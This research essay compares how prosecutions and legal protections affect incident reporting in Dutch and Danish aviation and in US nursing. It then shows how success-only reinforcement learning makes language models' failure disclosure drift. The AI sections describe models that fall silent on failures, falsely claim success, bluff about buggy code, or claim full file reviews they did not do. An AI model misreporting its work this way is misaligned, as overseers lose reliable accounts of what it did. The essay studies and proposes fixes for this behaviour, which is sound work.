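A ward manager who promises not to punish honest mistakes can't stop a prosecutor or a newspaper from pursuing them. In aviation, and more recently in American nursing, outsiders have publicly blamed people for mistakes at work, and some countries have passed laws to protect those who report them. Aviation authorities count the reports they receive, so researchers can compare the counts before and after an episode of public blame or a new law. Unlike surveys of intentions, these counts record reports that people actually filed, but they are not reporting rates.

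### A near miss at Schiphol

On 10 December 1998, in poor visibility, a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 was starting its take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when the pilots saw a tow truck pulling a Boeing 747 across the runway ahead. They stopped in time and nobody was hurt. According to *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, an assistant controller had an unclear radio exchange with the truck's driver, then gave a trainee controller her impression of where the truck was. Thinking it had already crossed, the trainee cleared the Delta jet for take-off. Other problems in the tower were that the assistant had no ground-radar screen, the buttons on a new panel were ambiguous, and the trainee's coach was also supervising the tower.

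The Dutch air traffic control agency, LVNL, investigated and made 23 recommendations, all aimed at areas such as design, staffing and handovers. But Dutch law makes it an offence to control air traffic in a way that could endanger people or property, and a prosecutor charged the coach, the trainee and the assistant.

Accounts of the case disagree about dates and the number of people convicted, mostly because they describe different stages. The prosecutor brought charges in 2000. In August 2001 a judge fined the coach and the trainee about $450 each and acquitted the assistant. Both sides appealed, and a higher court found all three guilty but imposed no punishment. Houtman (2009) dates that verdict to 8 November 2002 in *What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code*. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* gives the number of convictions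 as both two and three, in different passages.

According to *Mind your step!* (Brüggen and Smeitink, 2014), the controllers were prosecuted because the Delta captain told the aviation police about the incident, not because they had reported it themselves. Other controllers nevertheless became unwilling to report their own serious incidents. At the symposium, Job Brüggen, LVNL's safety manager, recalled their reasoning: "I'm not stupid, I'm not going to write myself a ticket."

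### From 45 reports to 26

According to both SKYbrary and Flight International journalist Moxon, controllers' reports fell by 50 percent. The *Safety Evolution Guide* from CANSO, the international association of air traffic agencies, gives LVNL's yearly counts of reported incidents caused by air traffic control.

| Year | Reports | Stage of the case |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 45 | Charges |
| 2001 | 36 | Two fines and an acquittal (August) |
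| 2002 | 26 | Three findings of guilt, no punishment (November) |
| 2003 | 27 | |
| 2004 | 45 | |

Reports fell by 42 percent between 2000 and 2002, so "halved" is a slight exaggeration if it refers to these counts. The numbers are small, but chance is an unlikely explanation. If incidents were independent and nothing had changed, two years would differ by this much only about 3 percent of the time. A bigger weakness is that the series has only one "before" year, and the prosecutor brought charges during that year.

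LVNL (2024) said that reports "tumbled" after the convictions in 2002. The timing doesn't quite fit, because reports had already fallen in 2001 and most of 2002 had passed before the final verdict. The charges and the first convictions are more plausible causes. Houtman charted a broader set of reports, in which the dip came in 2001.

Controllers may also have had fewer mistakes to report, because LVNL had just received 23 recommendations for making the tower safer and may have acted on them. The controllers' own explanation, and CANSO's statement that they reported only "comfortable" incidents, make it more likely that they were withholding reports. However, nearly all of this evidence comes from LVNL, which was furious about the prosecution and later campaigned to change the law. The many publications that repeat the claim do not independently confirm it.

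By 2004 reports were back at 45, more than two years before Dutch law protected people who reported. Brüggen and Smeitink say that reporting took about five years to recover, which fits these counts only if the five years began well before the final verdict. Part of the recovery may have come from LVNL asking for reports. It began to track runway incursions, where an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway by mistake, and told controllers that it wanted to hear about them. Reported incursions increased, and the executives "were not pleased". The safety staff carried on because they finally had good data to act on. If they had given in, controllers could have learned that their bosses preferred not to know about incursions.

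### What a comparison group would add

A before-and-after comparison shows how much reporting changed and when, but not what would have happened without the prosecution. Estimating that requires a similar group that the prosecution did not affect. Suppose that controllers in a neighbouring country with no court case filed 100 reports in 2000 and 80 in 2002. If LVNL's reports would also have fallen by 20 percent without the prosecution, one would expect 36 of them in 2002. The prosecution would then account for 10 missing reports instead of 19.

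A safety official at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, told Flight International that no such fall in reporting had appeared across Europe. This rough comparison makes a general decline a less likely explanation. But Eurocontrol's central reporting system was still new, so reports from countries that were just joining could have hidden falls elsewhere.

Houtman asked two Dutch airlines whether their pilots had reported less after an accident that led to a judicial investigation, which in one case ended in a prosecution. Neither airline had seen a fall in reporting. The airline whose case ended in a prosecution supplied a chart showing that reports rose overall. They dipped in 2003, but Houtman could not connect the dip to the start of the investigation.

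The airline credited the rise to a campaign to improve reporting, and said the prosecution might have had an effect that the figures didn't show. For example, if a prosecution cut reports by 20 percent while a campaign raised them by 50 percent, the airline would still see a 20 percent increase. The result shows that reporting does not always visibly collapse after a prosecution, though it doesn't rule out harm.

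Houtman suggests that controllers may have reacted more strongly because they work with many colleagues during a shift, while a pilot works with one. He did not investigate this in depth, but the explanation would make sense if people learn what happens to colleagues mainly by talking to each other. The pilots, controllers and many others he interviewed seldom gave fear of prosecution as their first reason for not reporting. They also mentioned shame and the difficulty of filing a report.

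A record that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report would be better still. Since December 2010, a system at Schiphol has warned tower controllers of possible runway collisions. If LVNL logs these warnings, it could check how often controllers also reported the incidents that triggered them.

### Protection and its exceptions

LVNL and the airline KLM spent years trying to persuade officials to protect people who reported. According to CANSO, some officials suggested that anyone unwilling to risk prosecution should find a different job. LVNL made more progress after it went to the press and members of parliament began to ask questions.

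The EU adopted a directive on aviation reporting in 2003. *Drawing the Line*, Hudson's paper for the Dutch parliament, quotes the directive's main protection: except in cases of gross negligence, governments had to refrain from legal proceedings over inadvertent violations that they knew about only from a mandatory report. A Dutch law implementing the directive took effect at the start of 2007.

The Dutch version explicitly makes exceptions for both intent and gross negligence, and adds two safeguards. Prosecutors need a judge's permission to obtain an airline's or air traffic agency's internal investigation of a reported incident. Even when they may prosecute the person who reported, they cannot use the report as evidence against her. But they can use it to guide their inquiries and as evidence against other people.

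The word "only" in the directive limits this protection to cases where the report is the police's sole source. A reporter loses it if they also hear about the incident from someone else. This would have happened at Schiphol, where the Delta captain went to the police. The controllers would have had to rely on the prosecution service's general policy of restraint.

A controller also has to guess whether others will see her mistake as gross negligence, which Hudson noted was apparently a difficult concept in Dutch law. Prosecutors, police and the aviation industry met regularly to discuss which mistakes should count, but at first they used invented cases and learned little. They now discuss real ones four times a year.

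*Van Registreren naar Regisseren* (2009), a report by the government-appointed Evaluatiecommissie Meldingsplicht Voorvallen Burgerluchtvaart, examined the law after two years. The national bureau that collects reports received about 8,000 in 2007 and 10,000 in 2008, far more than before. The increase is little evidence that people felt safer reporting, because it happened mainly because the law required them to report more kinds of events to the bureau. The committee's researchers could not determine how many incidents still went unreported.

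In those two years the bureau passed no reports to prosecutors. Yet the industry's trust in prosecutors remained fragile, because people did not distinguish between reported incidents and accidents, where prosecutors did get involved. Some of the interviews took place soon after a Turkish Airlines crash near Schiphol in February 2009, and the prosecutors' conduct after the crash came up prominently, although it was unrelated to the reporting law. People may remember one prosecution more easily than thousands of reports that led to none. The researchers also found that whether prosecutors acted depended partly on who held the post. Dutch prosecutors have since set up a specialised aviation centre, which launched a European network in September 2025, according to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Aviation* news page. This might make their decisions more predictable.

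The Evaluatiecommissie thought the biggest threat to people's willingness to report was that reporters received no useful feedback. It ranked prosecutors second. The bureau had five posts and a large backlog, and an expert panel set up to analyse the reports met about 25 times without analysing any.

EU Regulation 376/2014 replaced the directive and has applied since November 2015. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Instruction on the investigation and prosecution of civil aviation occurrences* (2020) explains that the regulation extends both the duty to report and the legal protection to accidents and serious incidents. The protection still excludes gross negligence and wilful violations.

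In 2024 LVNL described its reporting culture as "excellent" and said that prosecutors had brought no cases in civil commercial aviation for more than ten years. It said this while applying for recognition of its approach as good practice, and gave no reporting figures. CANSO puts the number of incident reports at about 2,000 a year, but this is not comparable with the 45 reports in 2000, which covered only incidents caused by air traffic control.

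The law may not be the only cause of any improvement. LVNL now tells prosecutors about serious incidents itself and later sends them its conclusions. According to LVNL's *Safety Communication*, it has also published these incidents since 2014, and prosecutors use the list to check that LVNL follows up on them.

### Denmark in both directions

Reporting fell similarly in Denmark after incident reports were disclosed. According to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by a director of the Danish aviation authority, the authority had to reveal the reports' contents in 1997 under the freedom of information act. Airlines and other operators criticized it, and accident investigators stopped giving it supplementary information. By 1998, the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level.

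Christensen does not mention any prosecutions, so public exposure alone may have been enough to discourage reporting, although pilots at the time also had no legal protection from prosecution.

A Danish law that came into force in August 2001 required aviation staff to report incidents, banned the aviation authority from disclosing the reports, and barred prosecutors from bringing cases based on them. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* adds that anyone who breaches this confidentiality commits an offence. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) states that reports about flight operations rose by more than 75 percent over the first two years compared with the old system.

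The authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. About 69 percent concerned flight operations, 24 percent air traffic control, and the rest technical faults and airports. The total can't be fairly compared with those of earlier years because it includes many air traffic incidents of a type that nobody had previously reported. But the increase seems to have lasted, since the authority still averaged about 3,700 reports a year up to March 2007.

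The published figures do not show whether the law made pilots more open than they had been before 1997. If reports had halved from 1,000 in 1996 to 500 in 1998, a 75 percent increase would have brought the total back only to 875. The actual recovery may have been larger, because the increase was more than 75 percent and reports could have partly recovered before 2001.

They also can't show which part of the law worked. The legal duty to report could have raised the number of reports even if nobody felt safer. The fall after 1997 suggests that confidentiality matters, and the Dutch fall suggests that protection from prosecution does too, but Denmark introduced the duty, confidentiality and protection at the same time. To separate their effects, it would have had to introduce them one by one, or in different parts of the industry at different times.

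Even after the law, a change in the number of reports could have more than one explanation. The Danish authority ran a campaign about runway incursions in autumn 2002. Reported incursions by private aircraft rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 by 2006. Christensen interpreted the drop as a sign of improvement. He may well be right, since the legal protection had not changed. But if the same drop had followed a prosecution, many people would have concluded that people were reporting less of what happened.

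### The nurse who reported her own error

In December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, meant to give a sedative to a 75-year-old patient, Charlene Murphey. She overrode the safeguards on a drug cabinet, typed "VE" and took out vecuronium, which causes paralysis. Murphey died. Vaught immediately reported the error and took responsibility, as safety experts ask people who make mistakes to do. The hospital fired her within a month.

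Prosecutors charged her after an anonymous tip led to a government investigation. Both sides at her trial agreed that the mistake was unintentional. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and abuse of an impaired adult, and she received three years' probation.

Many nurses predicted that their colleagues would stop reporting errors. Barber (2022), in *Why a nurse’s recent homicide conviction could make America’s hospitals even less safe*, quotes a nurse with 22 years' experience: "We will not report errors for fear of going to jail." The American Nurses Association gave a similar warning. These statements reflect real fear soon after the trial, but they do not show whether nurses went on to report fewer errors.

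In Becker's *What's changed 1 year after RaDonda Vaught's conviction?*, a safety leader at Cleveland Clinic described a "steady increase" in the rate of reported events over nine months, and Hackensack Meridian Health said that staff had reported more errors. Neither gave figures. Staff had more time to report as Covid cases declined, and Hackensack had made reporting easier and begun recognising employees who reported problems before they caused serious harm. Such reports could increase even if nurses kept quiet about the errors most likely to interest a prosecutor. Hospitals where reporting had fallen may also have been less willing to talk to a journalist.

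Nurses across the country heard about the conviction, so an unaffected comparison group is hard to find. A hospital could instead compare different kinds of report. If nurses are afraid of prosecution, they should report fewer of their own drug errors, but they have no reason to report fewer broken infusion pumps. A fall in drug error reports relative to pump reports would be better evidence of a chilling effect than a change in the total. The hospital could also check a sample of patient charts for errors, to rule out that nurses were making fewer of them.

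### Why a prosecutor is not a manager

The 42 percent fall at LVNL is a poor guide to how many reports a manager loses by scolding someone. A prosecution is rare, can take years and carries the threat of a criminal record, and the prosecutor does not work with the people who might report next. A manager usually reacts to a mistake within hours, and her staff soon get another chance to see how she behaves.

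The controllers' employer, LVNL, supported them, arguing that if anyone should face charges, it should be the agency, because it had trained the controllers, written the procedures and put the buttons together. Reports still fell, and Brüggen recalled that controllers would shout "Gestapo in the house" if an investigator entered the room. If controllers reported less because of the prosecution, an employer's support is not always enough to keep people reporting when someone outside the organization can punish them.

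A prosecution probably discourages mainly reports of mistakes that a safety department could not learn about any other way, since a controller whose mistake several pilots have seen may add little to her risk by reporting it. This prediction fits Houtman's finding that pilots and controllers report the incidents that recording equipment can trace.

### The case for accountability

Astrid Nienhuis, who prosecuted the Schiphol controllers, still defends her decision and has called the case "the solid start of Just Culture". She believes it was necessary because LVNL was trying to keep the police and the courts away from its mistakes. Ideally, she wanted the industry and its inspectors to take responsibility themselves, leaving prosecutors with nothing to do. LVNL later became much more open with prosecutors, which gives her argument some support, but it might have done so without the conviction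 of three people who were working with poor equipment.

Deterrence is a weak argument for prosecuting honest mistakes. Hudson saw no evidence that the threat of criminal proceedings makes aviation professionals more careful, and DEGAS (2009), a Dutch expert group on aviation safety, thought criminal law was unlikely to make flying safer. However, Hudson acknowledged that prosecutors also have a duty to represent the people who have suffered and to make sure the public learns what happened and why. A confidential report does not give a bereaved family representation or a public explanation.

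The Vaught case shows why a family might not want to leave the matter to the hospital. According to Barber, Vanderbilt did not report the error to state or federal officials as the law required, and its settlement with Murphey's relatives barred them from speaking publicly about it. An anonymous tip and a government investigation brought the facts out. This is a strong argument for outside scrutiny of hospitals, but a weaker one for convicting the nurse, who had already told the truth.

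Courts can also hold more senior people responsible. After two aircraft collided over Germany in July 2002, killing 71 people, a Swiss court convicted four managers at the air traffic company Skyguide, The Independent reported. It acquitted four other employees, including a controller who had been on a break. Convicting managers for the conditions in which people work may frighten front-line staff less than convicting one of their colleagues. But a manager who fears prosecution might prefer not to receive reports that prove she knew about a danger.

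Dutch law also lets people harmed by an incident ask a court to order a prosecution if the prosecutor decides against one. This makes the protection for reporters less certain, since no prosecutor can promise that a court will agree with the decision. But without this right, bereaved relatives who thought someone had been grossly negligent would have to accept the prosecutor's word that it was an honest mistake.

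## How scoring only success affects an AI model's failure reports

After the Dutch prosecutor charged the Schiphol controllers over a mistake, their colleagues reported less, even though the charges were not for reporting it. AI training can have a similar side effect, because a low score for failing at a task can also make the model less likely to report the failure.

Researchers can measure this effect more directly in AI models than in hospitals because the grader checks every answer, which lets them calculate the share of failures that the model reports.

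### Four attempts at one puzzle

Outcome-based reinforcement learning scores only whether the task succeeded. GRPO, a widely used method, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average.

Suppose the problem is to make 10 from the numbers 3, 5, 18 and 19, using each once. The model makes four attempts and solves it twice.

| How the attempt ends | Score | Score minus the mean |
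|---|---|---|
| 5 × (3 − (19 − 18)), which equals 10 | 1 | +0.5 |
| The same solution, after a longer search | 1 | +0.5 |
| 18 + 19 − 3 × 5, which equals 22, with no comment | 0 | −0.5 |
| The same wrong answer, then "this attempt failed" | 0 | −0.5 |

The mean score is 0.5, so training makes every word of the first two attempts more likely and every word of the last two less likely. The last attempt includes the words "this attempt failed", which receive the same penalty as the faulty search. This is an example of collateral credit, meaning reward or penalty applied to parts of a model's output that did not cause the result.

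If all four attempts had failed, each score would have equalled the mean and training would have changed nothing. Training therefore penalises admissions only on problems that the model sometimes solves. The penalty is largest on problems that the model nearly always gets right. If seven attempts out of eight succeed, the one failure scores 0.875 below the mean, whereas if only one succeeds, each failure scores 0.125 below it.

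When only success is scored, a failure the model reports gets the same score as one it doesn't report, so honesty carries no penalty. Training may still change how often the model reports failures, for two reasons.

Chance can change how often a model admits its failures when training scores only success. Making one ending less likely makes the alternatives more likely, so a penalty on a silent ending raises the probability of an admission next time. Suppose the model admits 70 percent of its failures. If it admits one and scores 0.5 below the mean, the basic update rule lowers the log-odds of an admission by 0.15 times the step size. If it stays silent and gets the same score, the rule raises them by 0.35 times the step size. These changes cancel on average, because 0.7 × 0.15 equals 0.3 × 0.35. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) derive a similar result for a model that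 chooses between two verdicts, where the average push towards a verdict is proportional to how much its reward exceeds the other's. But training uses only a few attempts at a time, and admissions and silent endings seldom occur in exactly the expected proportions. The reporting rate can therefore drift, and the score does not correct it.

The other reason is that the effect of rewarding successful attempts may carry over to failed ones. Successful attempts contain no admissions of failure, so rewarding them makes endings without admissions more likely. Bottman and Oblomkov saw something similar when they trained models to judge whether Python functions were correct. Rewarding the verdict "correct" on working functions also made the models more likely to give it on functions with bugs. In runs where finding a bug earned only slightly more reward than bluffing, the models almost stopped calling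 buggy functions buggy, then recovered. In one run that used only buggy functions, honesty rose from the start.

Chance alone would make failure reports unstable, while spillover would make them rarer.

### Twenty retrainings of one model

Feng and colleagues trained models on puzzles of this kind. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the Qwen2.5 language model, which is tiny by current standards, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 worked examples. Of these, 865 contained a correct solution and 135 ended with an accurate report of failure. They then applied outcome-based reinforcement learning for 300 steps, each with eight attempts at four puzzles. They repeated this second stage 20 times, changing only the order of the puzzles and the random choices the model makes as it writes.

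To measure failure disclosure, they used 20 puzzles that the starting model had failed and admitted failing, and sampled 24 answers per puzzle from each retrained model. Across the retrainings, the share of correct answers ranged from 0.340 to 0.490, while the share of failures that the models disclosed ranged from 0.257 to 0.903. Two developers who followed the same training procedure could therefore get models of fairly similar ability, one of which admitted about a quarter of its failures and the other about nine-tenths. The developers could not have predicted this difference from the success rate, which had almost no correlation with disclosure across the 20 runs.

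Mean disclosure fell from 0.677 in the starting model to 0.628 after training. Ten runs ended above the starting rate and ten below it, so the main effect at this point in training was instability, with at most a slight average decline.

The differences between runs grew gradually, with the standard deviation of disclosure rising from 0.061 after 15 steps to 0.139 after 150 and 0.185 after 300. A run's rank at step 150 was a poor predictor of its rank at step 300 (correlation 0.14, 95 percent interval −0.34 to 0.56). This looks more like random drift than a steady decline at different speeds in different runs.

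When a model did not disclose a failure, it sometimes ended without comment and sometimes claimed success. In one case it wrote "Yes! Verify:" and a calculation that came to 10, but it submitted an answer that came to 15. On average, 18 percent of failures ended with a false claim of success and 14 percent ended without comment.

Choosing puzzles on which the starting model had admitted failure could have distorted the results. But disclosure still ranged from 0.12 to 0.88 on the 80 other puzzles in the evaluation set. Feng and colleagues also tried other models, another task and another training algorithm.

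| Setting | Runs | Failures disclosed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters, arithmetic | 20 | 0.26–0.90 | 0.34–0.49 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion, arithmetic | 20 | 0.07–0.90 | 0.38–0.49 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion, shortest path through a grid | 20 | 0.00–0.99 | 0.46–0.61 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, arithmetic | 19 | 0.00–0.77 | 0.15–0.56 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion, arithmetic, with an instruction to report failure | 8 | 0.06–0.63 | 0.30–0.62 |
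| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion, arithmetic, with the algorithm PPO | 8 | 0.67–0.81 | 0.23–0.26 |

The contrast between unstable disclosure and stable success is clearest in the first three rows. In the two larger models, success also varied a good deal. The figures for the 32-billion-parameter model are probably too low, because the detector looks for particular phrases and missed some admissions. After correcting for these, the researchers put the range at 0.17 to 1.00.

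The PPO runs varied much less, but they also solved fewer puzzles, so the algorithm may not be the reason. Small tests with Gemma and Phi models, with only three runs each, didn't show the same large spread. These tests are weak evidence that some models are steadier, but they suggest that the instability is not inevitable.

Longer training on success alone may eventually suppress reports in some models, though there are too few runs to establish a trend. When the researchers continued three of the small Qwen runs to step 600, disclosure fell to 0.039 in one and to zero in the others, according to the main detector. A broader detector put it between 0.10 and 0.22. Disclosure in five runs of the 7-billion-parameter model still ranged from 0 to 0.918 at step 600.

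### Rounding errors and a polite phrase

Tiny differences in training can lead to very different reporting rates. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues kept the puzzles and random seed fixed and changed only how the computer divided each batch of 32 attempts into smaller groups for processing. This division affects the results only because computers round numbers, and adding them in a different order changes the rounding. Across six ways of dividing the batch, disclosure ended anywhere from 0.186 to 0.848, while success stayed between 0.327 and 0.463. When they repeated a run with the same division, they got identical results all five times.

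Training runs can also diverge late. The researchers saved a model halfway through training and continued from that point ten times, changing only the random choices in later attempts. Disclosure ended anywhere from 0.112 to 0.880. This was the most extreme result from eight such tests, and in half of them the researchers measured a neutral sentence instead of an admission. The standard deviation in the typical test was about 0.10.

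Habits other than failure reporting also drift in this way. In another experiment, the researchers put "Thanks for the question." in half of the successful examples and half of the failed ones before reinforcement learning began. After training, the phrase's frequency ranged from 0 to 0.90 across 20 runs. Because the phrase was equally common in successful and failed examples, it had no built-in tendency to attract penalties. A habit can evidently become unstable without a one-sided penalty.

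They then trained the model to use the same phrase when the prompt contained one visible marker and leave it out when the prompt contained another. At the end of training, 19 of 20 runs followed this rule perfectly even though the score still ignored the phrase, so a clear cue may help a model keep a habit. Failure reports lack such a cue, because the model has to work out for itself whether its answer is wrong.

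### Shielding the report from the score

If the penalty on admissions matters, removing it should change how often the model admits failure. Feng and colleagues first checked the penalty's direction in 517 groups that contained both successes and failures, and found that it worked against reporting in all of them. This result follows from the arithmetic, because reports come with failures and every failure in a mixed group scores below the mean. The count does not show how much the penalty affects behaviour.

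To find out, they shielded the report by leaving its words out of the adjustment, but still penalized the rest of the failed attempt. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, disclosure was higher with the shield in every pair, by an average of 0.19 (95 percent interval, 0.02 to 0.37).

Larger tests did not confirm this.

| Test of the shield | Pairs of runs | Average change in disclosure | 95% interval |
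|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, arithmetic | 3 | +0.19 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| First follow-up, arithmetic | 15 | +0.05 | −0.12 to 0.22 |
| Second follow-up, arithmetic | 20 | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.15 |
| Shortest path | 20 | −0.01 | −0.21 to 0.20 |

The follow-ups do not rule out a modest benefit, but the pilot probably overstated it. They also did not show that the shield makes retrained models more alike. In a further test with 20 pairs, the researchers removed the penalty for failure. They again found no reduction in the spread, and the success rate fell by about 6 percentage points, presumably because the model could no longer learn what to avoid from its failed attempts.

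Collateral credit therefore does occur in this kind of training, but it is a poor explanation for most of what happened to the reports. Chance seems to matter more, at least over 300 steps. Developers may therefore need to do more than protect the words of an admission to keep a model admitting its failures.

### A penalty for drifting from the starting model

A developer who wants to keep a habit that the score ignores can discourage the model from changing too much. Feng and colleagues did this with a frozen copy of the starting model. For each word of a failed answer in a valid format, they compared the probability that the copy gave to the word with the probability that the model in training gave to it. If r is the natural logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, the penalty for that word is proportional to

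e^r − r − 1

The penalty is zero when the two probabilities are equal. The expression equals about 6.7 if a word is ten times less likely than it was at the start, and about 1.4 if it is ten times more likely. The researchers multiplied these values by 0.04 so that the model could still learn to solve the puzzles, and they didn't apply the penalty to successful answers.

| Setting | Spread of disclosure, relative to training without the penalty | Mean disclosure, without and with | Change in success rate |
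|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, arithmetic | 0.47 | 0.63 and 0.68 | −6.0 points |
| 1.5 billion parameters, shortest path | 0.30 | No clear change | −8.3 points |
| 7 billion parameters, arithmetic | 0.32 | 0.32 and 0.80 | +6.9 points |

In all three settings, the retrained models became much more alike in how often they disclosed failures. The penalty also lowered the small models' success rate. Slower learning explains part of the benefit, because a model that has learned less has had less chance to drift. But when the researchers compared the penalised arithmetic models with unpenalised ones at an earlier stage, when both solved about the same share of puzzles, the penalised models still varied 36 percent less.

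The 7-billion-parameter model did better on both counts, though this result comes from a single task. The penalty more than doubled its mean disclosure and cut false claims of success from 27 to 14 percent of failures. Feng and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model keeping its original reporting behavior. If so, training on success alone had weakened that behavior, and the smaller model's average understates the problem in the larger one.

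Applying the penalty only where the report begins would sacrifice less success, but it did not detectably reduce the spread, whether it covered 16 tokens (words or parts of words) around that point or the short passage after the last attempt. Applying it to the failed reasoning before the report gave nearly the full benefit, with about the same loss of success. The benefit may be hard to separate from the loss, since the model also has to change its reasoning to solve more puzzles.

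Timing may also matter. When the researchers introduced the penalty halfway through training, the later runs differed less on average, but the reduction was not statistically clear. The penalty also preserves the starting model's behavior, so a model that starts out hiding its failures would tend to keep hiding them. Feng and colleagues cite other research on coding tasks where models could cheat, in which such penalties made the models' written reasoning a less faithful account of how they reached their answers.

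### Reports that no longer appear

A developer could instead reward honest reports directly, as methods with separate rewards for confessions do. But Feng and colleagues found that reward alone could not bring back accurate failure reports once a model had stopped making them. In their experiments, models wrote Python functions and could report whether the code had passed its tests.

Each of the main arithmetic runs used 9,600 attempts. If a model would admit only one failure in 100,000, a run would have about a 9 percent chance of including any admissions, even if every attempt failed. In the other 91 percent of runs, there would be no admission to reward. People can get stuck in a similar way through the hot stove effect.

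A reward can work if it comes earlier, while the model still has a reasonable chance of producing reports. In the arithmetic task, a reward at that stage led the model to start or resume reporting, although this evidence comes from three versions of the experiment with a single random seed.

### When "I don't know" scores zero

A model can also be open about its limits before it fails, by saying it doesn't know the answer. The usual scoring does penalise this kind of honesty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that a grader giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else treats "I don't know" as an error. A guess with a 20 percent chance of being right then scores 0.2 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing scores at least as well as admitting ignorance, however unsure the model is.

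When only success is scored, a model gains nothing by hiding a failure, but it can sometimes get a correct answer by guessing instead of admitting ignorance. Training on success is therefore likely to suppress "I don't know" more consistently than it suppresses failure reports.

Penalising wrong answers can make guessing score worse than admitting ignorance. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error loses 3 points. A guess with probability p of being right earns on average p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, which is positive only if p is above 75 percent. The 20 percent guess now averages −2.2 points, compared with 0 for "I don't know".

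Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. These tests matter even if developers never train on them, because developers use them to choose between models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of the research published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on a test of factual questions. o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters of its answers wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and so made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

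The same version describes an experiment with four leading models of the time. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced the number of wrong answers but also removed some correct ones, so accuracy fell for all four. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for an error in the question, so that a model can guess only when guessing is harmless.

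Their argument is mathematical and mainly about tests, but studies of training also support it. Liang, Zhai and Kang note in *Abstain-R1* (2026) that reinforcement learning can encourage models to guess at questions that have no answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" could significantly reduce wrong answers without badly damaging performance, particularly in larger models. Too large a reward for caution can cause false alarms. When Bottman and Oblomkov made the average reward for finding a bug three times the reward for calling a function correct, both of their code models said that about half of the working functions had bugs.

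### Failures that the model may not notice

Like hospital staff, a model may stay silent because it has not noticed its mistake. To find out which step in reporting fails, Feng and colleagues interrupted failed answers at the point where a report could begin. In the main arithmetic runs, the models disclosed 71 percent of failures without any intervention. Inserting a blank line, which came before the reports in the original examples, raised this to 83 percent. Adding a message that the answer was wrong produced no clear further increase, while supplying the first few words of an admission raised disclosure considerably more.

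This suggests that the models' difficulty lay partly in starting the report. But an outside message may not affect a model the same way as detecting an error itself, so the experiment cannot show what errors a model had detected when it reported none. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) leaves a similar question open about agents that carry out tasks in simulated environments. Some reported success after making no progress, and it is unclear whether they misjudged the situation or reported success because that was their default way to stop.

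Logic puzzles provide better evidence that a model can give false answers while still carrying information about the true ones. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a simple program to read the correct answer from a model's internal activity. The program could still do so after reinforcement learning had driven the model to bluff. It is unknown whether the same is true of silent failures in the arithmetic task.

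The detectors can also miss admissions. In one long run, the narrow detector found admissions in only 7 percent of failures, while broader ones found them in nearly 90 percent, because the model had changed its wording. An overseer who searched for the old phrases would have concluded that the model had stopped reporting failures.

Arithmetic puzzles and small models are also very different from the systems that people use at work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve much more capable models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review collections of files. In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file. In 80.4 percent of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a full review or did not mention that it had skipped files. These misleading reports are harder to excuse than a miscalculation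 because the agents could see which files they had opened.

Smyth and colleagues tested finished products, so their results cannot show whether scoring only success caused the misleading reports. Finding out would require retraining such a model several times under different scoring rules. Few developers could afford to train a leading model 20 times, and a developer who trained it only once could not tell whether its reporting rate was typical of the method or due to chance.

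## Rewarding or instructing AI models to admit failure

If training scores only success, a model's tendency to report failures can change by chance or as a side effect of rewarding other behavior. Developers who want those reports can reward honesty directly, or leave training unchanged and tell the finished model to report its failures.

### A second output with its own score

In December 2025 Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI published a training method based on confessions, which are reports a model writes about its own answer after giving it. According to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), the developer scores the answer as usual for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The developer then uses a system message to request the confession, which lists every instruction the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any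 uncertainties or judgement calls. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty.

For example, one user asked for a letter from a chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model got the counts wrong but labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)", which could fool a careless grader. In its confession, it admitted that it had not met the requirement.

The confession's score never changes the answer's score, so the model isn't penalized for admitting failure. The separation also addresses a problem that Sloof and colleagues raised about people, who might make mistakes on purpose if admitting them were rewarded too well. Here the reward for admitting a bad answer adjusts only the confession, so it does not directly encourage bad answers. Training the confession could still affect the answer, because both come from the same network, and *Split Personality Training*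 (2026) points out that this could in theory make answers worse. Its method puts the honest reporting in an add-on that stays switched off while the model answers.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess, then tested it on unfamiliar tasks designed to provoke cheating, made-up facts, broken instructions and scheming. On average, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4 percent of cases. That is a share of all cases, so the share of misbehaviour the model confessed depends on how often it misbehaved. It would be 78 percent if the model misbehaved in 20 percent of cases, and 93 percent if it misbehaved in 60 percent.

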